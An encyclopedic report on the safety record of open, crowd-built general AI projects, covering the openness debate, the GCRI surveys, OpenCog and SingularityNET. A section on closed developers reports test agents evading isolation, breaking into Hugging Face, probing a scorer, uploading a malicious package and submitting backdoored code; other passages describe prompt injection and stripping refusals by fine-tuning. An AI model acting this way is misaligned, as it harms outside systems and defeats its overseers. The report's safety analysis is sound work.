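# The safety record of open, crowd-built general AI projects

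## What counts as a crowd-built general AI project, and how its safety can be judged

General AI (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of tasks, as people can, instead of in one field such as chess or translation. Large companies now dominate the attempt to build it, but since about 2000 volunteers, loose research communities, prize entrants and open-source developers have also tried, in public and often with little money. A project is crowd-built if people outside any single employer choose to do a substantial part of the work, by writing code, collecting data, lending computing power or entering a contest. Supporters have long argued that building powerful AI in the open is safer, while critics argue that it is more dangerous. These projects are the closest available test of those claims.

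### Terms and boundaries

Many of the early projects were cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind that combine memory, reasoning, learning and attention in one software system. OpenCog is one, and Ben Goertzel, who co-founded it in 2008, lists OpenNARS, MicroPsi and AERA among the others. Later groups built large language models, programs that learn to produce language from large amounts of text. More recently, much of the work has moved to agent frameworks, software that lets a language model pursue a goal by taking actions such as running commands or sending email. A framework often contains no model and instead sends requests to one that a company runs.

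Software is open source when its developers publish the source code and allow anyone to read, change and redistribute it. The term is harder to apply to language models, which also depend on weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer can publish the weights while keeping the training code and data private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the evidence, classifies Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as open-weight models of this kind. BLOOM, the BigScience project's model, is one step more open, since BigScience released the weights, data and code but limited their use. Reviewers can read a change to source code line by line, but not a change to several billion weights, so to judge a model's safety they have to test its behaviour or know who trained it and on what.

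A project counts as crowd-built general AI if outsiders did substantial work on it and it has either a general aim or a general-purpose product. A general-purpose product is enough because a system that handles many kinds of task raises the same safety questions whatever its makers called it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" approach, with minimal collaboration until the model is out, and names EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin as exceptions. It draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. This report therefore covers the models of EleutherAI and BigScience but not Llama or DeepSeek R1, regardless of how many people have since adapted those two.

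### From a stranger's change to a user's machine

How such a project dealt with safety can be judged by how its members coordinated the work, what they vetted, and what they did about harm. Coordination covers who could contribute and who had the power to decide. Vetting means any check on a contributor or a contribution before the project accepts or distributes it. For harm, a published policy is evidence of what members intended, and should be treated separately from evidence of what they did, such as rejecting a contribution or repairing a flaw.

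An imaginary open-source assistant crashes whenever an email arrives without a subject line. A stranger who has run into the crash copies the project's public code, corrects four lines and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval. Automatic tests run on the new version. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept or reject changes, then compares the old and new lines, perhaps asks for a revision, and merges the change into the main code. When the project next publishes a release, a script packages everything that maintainers have merged since the last one, and users install it, many through automatic updates. The stranger's four lines now run on all of those users' machines with whatever access to mail and files the assistant has, even though nobody in the process had to know who the stranger was.

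Automatic tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so most of the protection depends on the maintainer reading the contribution. Some contributions are never reviewed. For example, agent frameworks take add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions for doing a task. Where anyone can publish a skill in a public catalogue, called a registry, people may install a skill that nobody has reviewed, without reading it themselves.

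### Four kinds of harm

The most familiar kind of harm comes from an unintentional flaw in the software that lets an attacker in or deletes a user's files. Developers respond by releasing a corrected version, which protects only the users who install it. They also publish a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and its fix. The flaw may also receive a number in the public catalogue called CVE.

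Bad data is harder to repair. False, private, abusive or deliberately planted material can get into a training set, and the finished model may reproduce it. Deleting the entry afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it.

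Misuse requires no defect, because it happens when someone uses a working system to cause harm. Sometimes they fine-tune the system first, which means training the finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also point to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

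An agent can also do harm that no person intended, for instance by breaking into a system to try to finish its task. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. Some incidents fit more than one category. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or file, and the agent treats it as a command. The attacker misuses the system, the software lacks a defence, and the agent carries out the act.

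### What a clean record is worth

A project may have no reported harm because its maintainers were careful or because its system was too weak to hurt anyone. A reasoning program that never got beyond laboratory puzzles would have an empty record even if its maintainers were reckless. An empty record is useful evidence of careful practice only when the system has enough ability, access and users that poor practice would probably have led to reported harm.

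A clean record is also evidence of safety only if someone was looking for harm. Casper and colleagues point out that no one can centrally monitor an open-weight model, and that researchers struggle to trace where copies go and what people do with them. Misuse of a volunteer-built model could therefore leave no trace in the project's own files. Open models are losing the protection that came from being less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

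### The argument over openness

The dispute about openness began before most of the evidence existed. In 2008 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Open Source AI* that whoever designs or pays for superhuman AI acts on behalf of all humanity, whether or not they accept the role. He argued that people who act for others are prone to corruption unless those others can see what they do, and that an open design lets the public see. It also lets as many people as possible search for errors. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove an AI would remain friendly as it developed, so he considered examination by many people the next best protection. If somebody did produce a proof, he thought publishing it openly would be the best way to find its mistakes. Goertzel and Joel Pitt made a longer case along these lines in 2012.

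Hibbard also drew on his own experience. In 1989 he had released Vis5D, a three-dimensional visualisation system, as open source, and the troubles he had feared never came. He rightly called this anecdotal. It is also weak evidence because visualisation software could do little harm, whoever worked on it.

He conceded that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI, but argued that well-meaning and competent builders would outcompete them. He also expected democratic governments to win the race, since they had more resources than anyone else and would have years of gradual progress in which to react. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, added that the first human-level systems would need more computing power than most institutions have, which would make them hard to hide. This argument concerns building AI, and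 it is weaker once a developer has published a finished model, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. It still partly holds for the largest open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so misuse at the frontier is mainly a danger from well-resourced actors.

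The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), was more worried, because openness could intensify competition. If every developer has the same code and algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose the leader then needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. If rivals are close behind, it cannot take that time without losing the lead to someone less careful. A larger field is also more likely to include at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards. The same competitive pressure discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

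Bostrom also answered Hibbard's points. He argued that secrecy stops outside experts from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer, so at first glance the two effects cancel out. He allowed that safety might gain more from outsiders than performance would, because developers can delude themselves about safety more easily, and he thought openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good". On the fear of a self-appointed elite, he agreed that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the future, but he worried about the alternative, a world in which many independent actors hold a technology that favours attack over defence. Several AIs built from one open design might also share a flaw, which would undercut the hope that "good" systems will hold the bad ones in check. His later paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), proposes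 wide international shareholding in the companies that build AGI, which addresses the fear of an elite without depending on giving away code.

According to a note in his 2017 paper, openness can make an exceptionally conscientious group less careful overall by letting in less conscientious people, and most groups will think they are exceptional. This applies fairly strongly to volunteer projects.

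The race argument matters most for developers near the front, where few crowd-built projects have been. Two other objections apply more directly to such projects: nobody can undo a release, and anyone can remove its safeguards. The first barely appears in Bostrom's paper, but Victoria Krakovna raised it in 2016 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. She argued that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI was different from sharing papers and data, because anyone with enough computing power could start the AGI and it would be difficult to shut down.

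Her point holds in a milder form for present-day models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI cannot withdraw. Platforms can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working. Users can also remove safeguards, either by switching off a filter that sits outside the model or by fine-tuning away the refusals that the model learned in training. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode those refusals by accident.

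Defenders of open release reply that the proper measure is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may well outweigh this added risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same judgment, but also warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A partial technical remedy is to remove harmful material from the data before training, which can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added later, though it may also weaken some useful abilities.

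Tse and colleagues go further and find no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control worse than proprietary release does. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, and the finding is an absence of evidence, with the limits already described. It still suggests examining whether reviewers read what they approve, since they protect users only if they do, and what the released system can do, since an irreversible release matters more when the system is more capable.

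### A yardstick from closed developers

Closed developers have had safety failures too, despite their central control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, where many open-model developers publish their work. OpenAI employed the staff and controlled the machines, on a scale no crowd-built project has matched. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a group of about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR, an independent evaluator, had three investigators at OpenAI for six days in all. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts,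 and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account.

Anthropic's models entered real outside systems in four incidents. The company's first review, of 141,006 test runs, found three and missed one from January 2026, which staff discovered that August. Anthropic (2026) was most concerned by the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber exercise 122 times in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project.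 According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the code would have reached the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers if the maintainer had merged it. A bystander warned publicly that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but considered several cases near misses because preventing harm had depended on human vigilance. It also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as the models grew more capable.

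## Cognitive architecture projects and what two surveys found about their safety work

Most of the evidence on cognitive architectures, the oldest family of projects covered here, consists of what developers wrote about safety. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, collected such statements twice. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 across 37 countries. Both surveys are now dated. The team gathered most of the later data between June and September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and nobody appears to have repeated the count since.

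### How GCRI found and coded the projects

The rise from 45 projects to 72 mostly reflects a better search. For both surveys, the researchers went through the field's main journal and conference proceedings, consulted earlier technical reviews and ran keyword searches in English. In 2020 they added reader suggestions and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, the main host for open-source code. These additions produced 26 of the 39 projects new to the list. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that at least 70 projects had been running in 2017, so the field had barely grown.

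The surveys set a low bar for counting a project as running. Any visible update in the previous three years was enough, even a change to a website, and a project that disbanded in 2019 still counted in 2020. The surveys separately listed groups that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it.

Each project then received one of four codes for safety. "Active" meant that it had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety, "moderate" that its members acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" that they argued the concerns were wrong or misguided. "Unspecified" meant that public sources did not show which of these applied. The codes covered the safety of AGI itself, chiefly the risk that people lose control of it. Microsoft's AI research group was coded "unspecified" despite its extensive work on aircraft safety.

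When a project fitted two codes, the researchers chose the more favourable one, which makes dismissal look rarer than it was. They coded the company Susaro as active on safety because its website promised systems with an "unprecedented degree of safety", although its leader, Richard Loosemore, had written that a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios was logically incoherent.

### Results by institution and by openness

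In 2020 the researchers coded 18 projects as active on safety, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive. They could not identify a position for the other 38, more than half of the total.

Baum concluded in 2017 that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety. The 2020 survey repeats the criticism of academics, but its data give it little support. Among projects based purely in companies, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) based purely in universities. Counting only active projects reverses the order, with 4 of the 13 academic projects (31%) and 9 of the 42 corporate ones (21%). Three of the four purely nonprofit projects were active, including OpenCog. The academic group is so small that recoding one project would change its share by almost eight percentage points.

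The survey also bears on the argument over openness. The researchers found source code online for 33 projects, learned that 5 more would supply it on request, and found none for 34. Counting the individual project entries in the appendix gives this breakdown:

| Source code | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 10 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 33 |
| On request | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
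| None found | 5 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 34 |
| All projects | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 72 |

A larger share of the open projects than of the closed ones were active on safety (30% against 15%), but the difference is not statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, gives a probability of about 15% that a gap at least this large would appear if openness and safety work were unrelated. Researchers conventionally require a probability below 5% before they treat a difference as real. Adding the moderate projects gives 16 of 33 open projects against 11 of 34 closed ones, which is no more conclusive.

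The table is also an imperfect measure of crowd-built AI, because it counts a project as open if any of its AGI-related code was available for download. The open group therefore includes OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, both of them active on safety. Without those two, the share of open projects active on safety falls to 8 of 31. Of the 33 open projects, 12 were in the smallest size class, with roughly five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The table gives no good reason to think that open projects neglected AGI safety more than closed ones did, and only a weak hint that they neglected it less.

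### What the codes leave out

The codes were sometimes based on little evidence. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small US company, was coded active for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable in a slogan. Mauhn, a Belgian company that promised a focus on "ethics and safety" in its motto, was coded only moderate. The brain-inspired architecture Leabra is coded active in its own entry because of a 2017 paper with some initial ideas for safer AGI, but the introduction to the same appendix gives "moderate" as the right code for that paper. OpenCog was coded active and SingularityNET unspecified, although Ben Goertzel led both.

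Fitzgerald and colleagues called their method interpretive, published the reasoning behind each code and invited readers to check it. They also recognized that public statements could mislead, since some teams may work on safety without announcing it and others may present themselves as responsible while behaving recklessly. They suggested interviewing developers as a next step.

Even with interviews, the survey would have been poorly suited to judging crowd-built projects. It covers seven attributes: institution, open code, military connections, country, goals, safety and size. None of them concerns whether a project accepts changes from strangers or who reads those changes first. The survey could class a team as active on safety for publishing a careful paper on the goals of a future AGI, even if the team merged every pull request unread. The researchers also did not look for incidents,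 so the survey does not show how much harm the projects caused or avoided.

The other large gap is deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which is the technique behind today's language models. The researchers excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly aimed at AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and they would have dominated the survey. They acknowledged that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. The most capable general-purpose systems have since come from that field. Apart from a few entries such as OpenAI and DeepMind, the survey covers a branch of AI outside the main line of progress.

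### Who controls Soar, ACT-R and NARS

Three of the best-known architectures in the survey came from university research groups. Soar dates from 1981 and has a spinoff company, SoarTech. John Laird leads the project at the University of Michigan. ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, is both a theory of human thinking and software for simulating it. Pei Wang at Temple University designed NARS to reason from tentative experience, on the assumption that it will always be short of knowledge and computing resources.

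All three groups publish code, but much of the outside work comes through research collaboration. The survey lists seven partner institutions for Soar, in the United States, Israel and Britain. ACT-R's website listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but the list included people who had left long ago. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not confirm any current partners.

Soar and OpenNARS, the open-source version of NARS, are on GitHub, where a project's owners decide who can merge changes. ACT-R's developers distribute it from a Carnegie Mellon website. The groups that run these accounts and sites therefore control the official versions. Because the academic field is small, they will often already know a contributor, which is a form of informal vetting, though probably more for scientific merit than for safety.

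They control only the official version, and anyone could publish a separate project that builds on the same ideas. Patrick Hammer, a researcher in Wang's team, did this with ANSNA, which combines ideas from NARS with several other designs.

The survey found no identifiable position on safety for Soar or ACT-R. ACT-R's description of itself dealt only with academic research and did not mention wider effects. The survey counted NARS as active on safety because Wang had written about "motivation management", which concerns how the system handles its goals and whether it stays reliably under control. In a 2011 interview he suggested that NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021. It did not, so his safety ideas have never been tested in the conditions he intended them for. The system's limited ability explains any clean record at least as well as his precautions do.

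For Soar and ACT-R, the more immediate question was deliberate military use. The 2020 survey identified military connections in nine projects, including these two. ACT-R had received money from the US Office of Naval Research, and SoarTech listed research laboratories of the US Army, Navy and Air Force among its customers. Most of the nine connections involved basic research. SoarTech was an exception because it heavily advertised military applications, though the survey described these as incremental improvements to what armed forces could already do.

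### AERA's refusal of military work

The researchers could identify only the Human Brain Project and AERA as having no military connection. European Union funding restricted the Human Brain Project to civil purposes, while AERA adopted the same restriction voluntarily.

Kristinn Thórisson leads AERA at Reykjavik University, in partnership with the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM). He and his colleagues want to understand the mind and to build a practical AGI. The survey coded AERA as active on safety because the group had argued that, with certain design principles, it would be easy to keep an AGI safe while it improved itself. The institute's position on military work is much more specific than that argument, and is a commitment about the present rather than a claim about a future system.

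In August 2015 the institute adopted an ethics policy for peaceful research. IIIM (2015) said that its employees and board supported the policy unanimously, and that it wanted researchers to actively help prevent abuse of the knowledge they produce. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) called the institute the first research centre in the world to repudiate developing robotic technology for military operations. The institute more cautiously called its policy the first of its kind "as far as we know".

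IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy* still sets out this commitment, in a version the board updated on 6 April 2025. It rules out work intended to injure people or cause them severe emotional distress, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, serve unlawful activities, or prepare for violence or war. Under the policy, the institute also refuses all military funding and will not collaborate with organisations that receive any military funding or are under military control.

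The institute will not work with a civilian institution if military funds sponsored 15% or more of its projects over the past five years. A university laboratory that ran 40 projects in that time would be ineligible if six or more had military sponsors.

Few projects in the survey offered anything so specific. A journalist or rival could check the rule against the funding acknowledgements in the institute's papers and its partners' project lists, which is not possible with a general promise to build safe AI. The rule is still evidence of intention, however, and the survey does not independently confirm it, because the researchers based AERA's "no military connection" code on the ethics policy itself.

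The policy also binds only the institute, whereas the survey names Reykjavik University as AERA's lead institution. The researchers found no public code for AERA in 2020, but IIIM now publishes it on GitHub. The institute can choose its partners, but it can't choose who downloads the code. The Human Brain Project had worried that armed forces might put openly published code to harmful use. It supplied its own code only on request, which at least gives the owner a chance to ask who wants it.

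### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project is a current project of this kind that has written contribution rules. Its members are building a system called Monty. The project shares its name with a theory of the brain that Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta released in 2018.

Under the Thousand Brains Project's *Governance* rules, anyone may report a problem or submit a pull request. A small group of maintainers directs the project, and a lead maintainer decides when the others cannot agree. The project expects its maintainers to have a strong bias towards Monty's design philosophy, so a newcomer who wants to change the system's direction is unlikely to succeed.

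The Thousand Brains Project has several checks for outside contributions. It aims to sort incoming reports at least once every business day, and a maintainer can accept a report, ask for more information or reject it as invalid. According to the project's *Pull Requests* guide, contributors must sign a licence agreement before the project can accept their code. The agreement settles legal rights but doesn't establish whether the code is safe. Substantial changes go through the *Request For Comments (RFC)* process, which calls for a design proposal and consensus among the community and the maintainers. Bug fixes and other small changes can go straight to a pull request.

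The Thousand Brains Project's *Ways to Contribute* page invites outsiders to review other people's pull requests and lists security among the reasons, along with quality and functionality. This puts Hibbard's hope of many eyes into practice, but it works only if people accept the invitation and know what to look for. The project also has a rule for code written by language models, a problem that did not exist when GCRI did its surveys. Its *Large Language Model Use* guidance permits such code in principle but advises contributors to limit it, citing concerns about quality.

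These written rules don't show how closely the maintainers read what they merge, but they are more informative about vetting than any classification in the 2020 survey. The survey classified HTM, Numenta's earlier project, as dismissive because Hawkins had written in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." That remark predates the Thousand Brains Project and does not commit its present maintainers. Even a developer who doubts that AGI will ever be dangerous may want a second person to read every change, because bad code wastes everyone's time.

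## OpenCog, Hyperon and SingularityNET

OpenCog, launched in 2008, is an open-source attempt to build a general AI from many programs that share one memory. Its leaders wrote at length about the ethics of a future AGI, but the project's main GitHub page has no rules for reviewing a stranger's code. The Thousand Brains Project, by contrast, has detailed contribution rules. Ben Goertzel has since moved on to a rewritten version of OpenCog called Hyperon. He also founded SingularityNET, a network built on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Holders of the network's tokens, which are tradable units recorded on that ledger, can vote on how it spends some of its money.

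### Who started it and who runs it

The Singularity Institute for AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded OpenCog but later came to prefer closed development of AGI, according to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). The institute studied how to make advanced AI act for human benefit. Goertzel and Pitt called its work admirable, but thought that much of it did not address the problems of an open project. The institute's early role is not evidence that it reviewed OpenCog's code or endorsed what came later.

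Companies and volunteers both contributed to OpenCog. Goertzel and Pitt worked for a company, Novamente LLC. By 2024 OpenCog's GitHub page listed spin-off work in robotics (for Hanson Robotics), finance and genomics, with a note that these commercial projects "don't pay the bills". There the project also invited bored software developers, students and academics to help, and offered paid support to businesses. All of them were to contact one person, the developer Linas Vepstas. The page does not show whether a second person must review a change before the account's owners merge it.

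By then the work had split between two groups. OpenCog still supported the original shared memory, the AtomSpace, but classed its main reasoning engine and its attention system as abandoned. Goertzel's team was developing new versions of these parts for Hyperon within SingularityNET, which he had founded in 2017. Open-source licences make such a split easy, because neither group needs the other's permission to continue.

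### How the parts share one memory

The AtomSpace stores knowledge as a network of entries called atoms. Each atom is either an item, such as "ball", or a link between atoms. A link can join several atoms and can itself be linked to others, so the network can hold statements about statements. Atoms also have numbers attached, such as how likely a statement is to be true.

One OpenCog demonstration was a virtual dog that played fetch. In simplified form, when the owner throws a ball in the game, a program might record this in the AtomSpace. The attention system, Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), would then raise the priority of the ball, the owner and related memories, so that the other programs do not spend time on everything else stored there.

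Next, the reasoning engine, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), looks for useful conclusions. Suppose the AtomSpace records that fetching the ball pleases the owner 80% of the time, and that the owner keeps playing 90% of the time when pleased and 20% of the time otherwise. If fetching affects the game only by pleasing the owner, the chance that the game continues after a fetch is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. PLN adds this conclusion to the AtomSpace. Another component, MOSES, can generate many small programs for chasing the ball, test them and keep the best. After the dog acts, the result is stored in the AtomSpace too, where all the components can use it.

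This design has a safety advantage, since a person can look up the steps that led to a conclusion, which is much harder in a large neural network. But one false or malicious entry can mislead every part of the system that reads it. When Goertzel and Pitt considered running OpenCog on volunteers' computers, they recognised that someone might insert knowledge designed to corrupt its goals. They hoped that size would protect the network, as it does Bitcoin's, because no individual could easily take over enough of it.

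### Why Goertzel and Pitt gave up on guarantees

"Friendly" AI is Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. Yudkowsky had discussed designs that could be proved Friendly, but Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. It would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of human morality, which philosophers have never agreed on. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would also need a formal model of the physical world, and physics has no complete and consistent theory to base one on. Goertzel and Pitt therefore aimed only to make a good outcome more likely.

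They leaned towards open development as the safer approach, but called this an intuition. Like Hibbard, they distrusted self-appointed elites and expected outsiders to catch errors. They also did not think secrecy gave reliable protection, since a rival could take over a secretive group by force, its leaders could be corrupted, or a member could defect.

They conceded that terrorists or other malicious people might fork an open project (copy its code and develop it separately) into something "terribly dangerous and destructive". They found it partly reassuring that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because their members seldom have the skills to turn it into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extended. It is weaker once a project releases a finished system.

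Goertzel and Pitt also thought governments were unlikely to stop AGI. They argued that officials would struggle to separate AGI research from profitable ordinary software before an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that convinced the public that human-level AI was near. Afterwards, the benefits would be so obvious that not every country would give them up. The person who posted the paper to the forum LessWrong found this convincing, but other commenters pointed out that governments had restricted cryptography and copying. Another replied that the cryptography rules had failed and that copyright worked only sporadically.

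### What became of the nine proposals

The paper contains nine proposals, listed here in their original order. "Attempted" means the developers did substantial work towards a proposal. None counts as built, because none led to working software or an established practice that did what was proposed.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Give the AGI the capacity for every kind of ethical knowledge | Only argued |
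| Teach it ethics through experience, in stages | Only argued |
| Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | Attempted |
| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people closely | Attempted in part |
| Connect it closely to people and information online | Only argued |
| Help people with opposing views to reach consensus | Only argued |
| Create a community of AGIs that support one another | Attempted |
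| Advance AGI software and ethical theory together | Attempted |
| Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later | Attempted |

The proposal on ethical knowledge starts from the idea that people judge right and wrong in several ways. They recall similar cases, feel what others feel, reason from principles, follow good habits, notice when ethics matters and manage their own goals. Goertzel and Pitt matched each ability to a type of memory in OpenCog. Several of the memory systems existed, but Goertzel and Pitt mostly wrote that they "may" be used for ethics. The developers later abandoned some parts the proposal relied on, including PLN and the original attention system.

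In 2012, ethical teaching for OpenCog's characters was still a plan. Human players would teach the characters in a game world by rewarding or correcting them and explaining why. The lessons would match each character's stage of development, so it would learn to share before learning about abstract justice.

The goal hierarchy got further. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have a few stable top goals and derive smaller ones from them, because human motives are changeable and people often abuse power. OpenCog's game characters had a working motivation system, based on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory, with needs such as energy, certainty and company. But Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these needs to promote Friendliness. The system could hold goals, but it lacked the ethical goals that would make it a safety measure.

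A 2012 proposal, made when self-improvement was still hypothetical, was to give an AGI a strong motive to consult people and other AGIs while it changed itself, even if this slowed it down. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel reported that his team's OmegaClaw agents were revising their own code and architecture after reflection and conversations with people. These conversations match the human involvement in the proposal, but he does not mention a speed limit or say who must approve a change before it runs.

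Two of the proposals concern the "Global Brain", the combined network of people, computers and information on the internet. An AGI would learn ethics from many people at once, and online tools would collect humanity's values to guide the AGI's top goals. Goertzel and Pitt took as their model a method used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents worked through possible futures together until they found a shared position that kept the essentials of each view. They preferred this to a simple average of opinions, but called building and popularising such tools a significant challenge. SingularityNET later collected votes on grants, a much simpler task.

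In the proposed community of AGIs, members with similar ethics would correct any that began to misbehave. To do this, the AGIs would have to understand one another's thoughts. OpenCog planned a translation system for this, called Psynese, but had not implemented it by 2012. SingularityNET has since developed infrastructure for networks of AI programs, but there are no AGIs to form the community. Goertzel and Pitt also admitted that the community could not stop a member that suddenly became far more intelligent while its values changed.

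The proposal to advance software and theory together produced papers, including a 2008 theory of how an AI's ethics might mature, but no rule that development must wait if the theory falls behind. The paper that made the proposal also considers an "AGI Nanny", an AI that could watch the world and forcibly stop anyone from creating more advanced AGI too early. It raises the questions of how such a system could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. It also anticipates that one team might build the Nanny while a less patient team raced ahead with its own fork of the same code.

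### The case for building AGI sooner

Goertzel and Pitt defended the last proposal by arguing that delay would make AGI development faster and more dangerous when it came. The proposal seems to contradict the others, because people who fear that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it usually want more time. They reasoned that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same AGI design would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022. Starting early would give researchers a slow period in which to study weak systems and correct their theories. If they waited, people with less concern for ethics could use much greater computing power to rush ahead.

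The LessWrong poster thought the overall approach would fail in a "hard takeoff" (a very rapid rise in an AI's intelligence) or a serious hardware overhang (where plenty of computing power already exists when someone finds the right design). Another participant in the LessWrong thread *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* called the "sooner" argument shaky and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the argument's assumptions, though it does not make the argument wrong.

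The most doubtful assumption is that early work by careful people leaves everyone else's pace unchanged. An open project gives its advances to careless developers too, so it may shorten the slow period its own developers hope to use. OpenCog probably did little harm in this way, because it never came close to AGI. For the same reason, its developers never got the early experience with increasingly capable systems that was supposed to justify the hurry.

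### Who votes, and on what

SingularityNET gave outsiders a formal way to decide how to spend money, which OpenCog had lacked. Its Deep Funding programme pays developers for projects that support the network and its AGI research. SingularityNET (2024) announced more than $1 million in grants to complement its own research. *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025) reported awards to 16 projects, including work on quantum computing and on systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

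*Welcome to Module 203*, an introduction to Deep Funding, explains that holders of SingularityNET's token, AGIX, could vote on proposals. Deep Funding combined the square root of each voter's token balance with a score for taking part in the community. The square root reduced the advantage of large holders. Before the participation score was counted, someone with 10,000 tokens had 100 times the weight of someone with one token, instead of 10,000 times.

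The formula also rewards people who pretend to be several voters. If that holder splits the 10,000 tokens evenly across 100 accounts, each account has 100 tokens and a weight of 10, for a total weight of 1,000, ten times as much as before. The system therefore has to detect which accounts belong to the same person. Photrek, a firm that worked on the voting system, designed a version that would check identities while protecting privacy and give more weight to contributions other than money.

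These safeguards make a vote fairer, but they do not make the voters better at judging risk. Proposals included a $50,000 knowledge service for Hyperon and a tool for simulating reputation-based voting. The closest the programme came to a safety vote was probably BGI Nexus, a $500,000 round in which the community chose projects that used AI for social benefit. Deep Projects, as Deep Funding has been called since March 2026, capped each award at $50,000. Choosing a worthwhile application is different from deciding whether a system is safe to release. The known votes decided who received money and whether SingularityNET should join a larger alliance, and none decided a safety question of that kind.

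### The Alliance and its dispute with Ocean

That larger alliance tested whether independent groups could coordinate through tokens. In March 2024, SingularityNET, the agent company Fetch.ai and the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol announced the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. They planned to combine their tokens, with Fetch.ai's FET as the base. This time, voting power was fully proportional to holdings, as the alliance's *How do I vote on the proposal?* promised AGIX holders "one token one vote". A significant majority approved the merger, according to CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance*.

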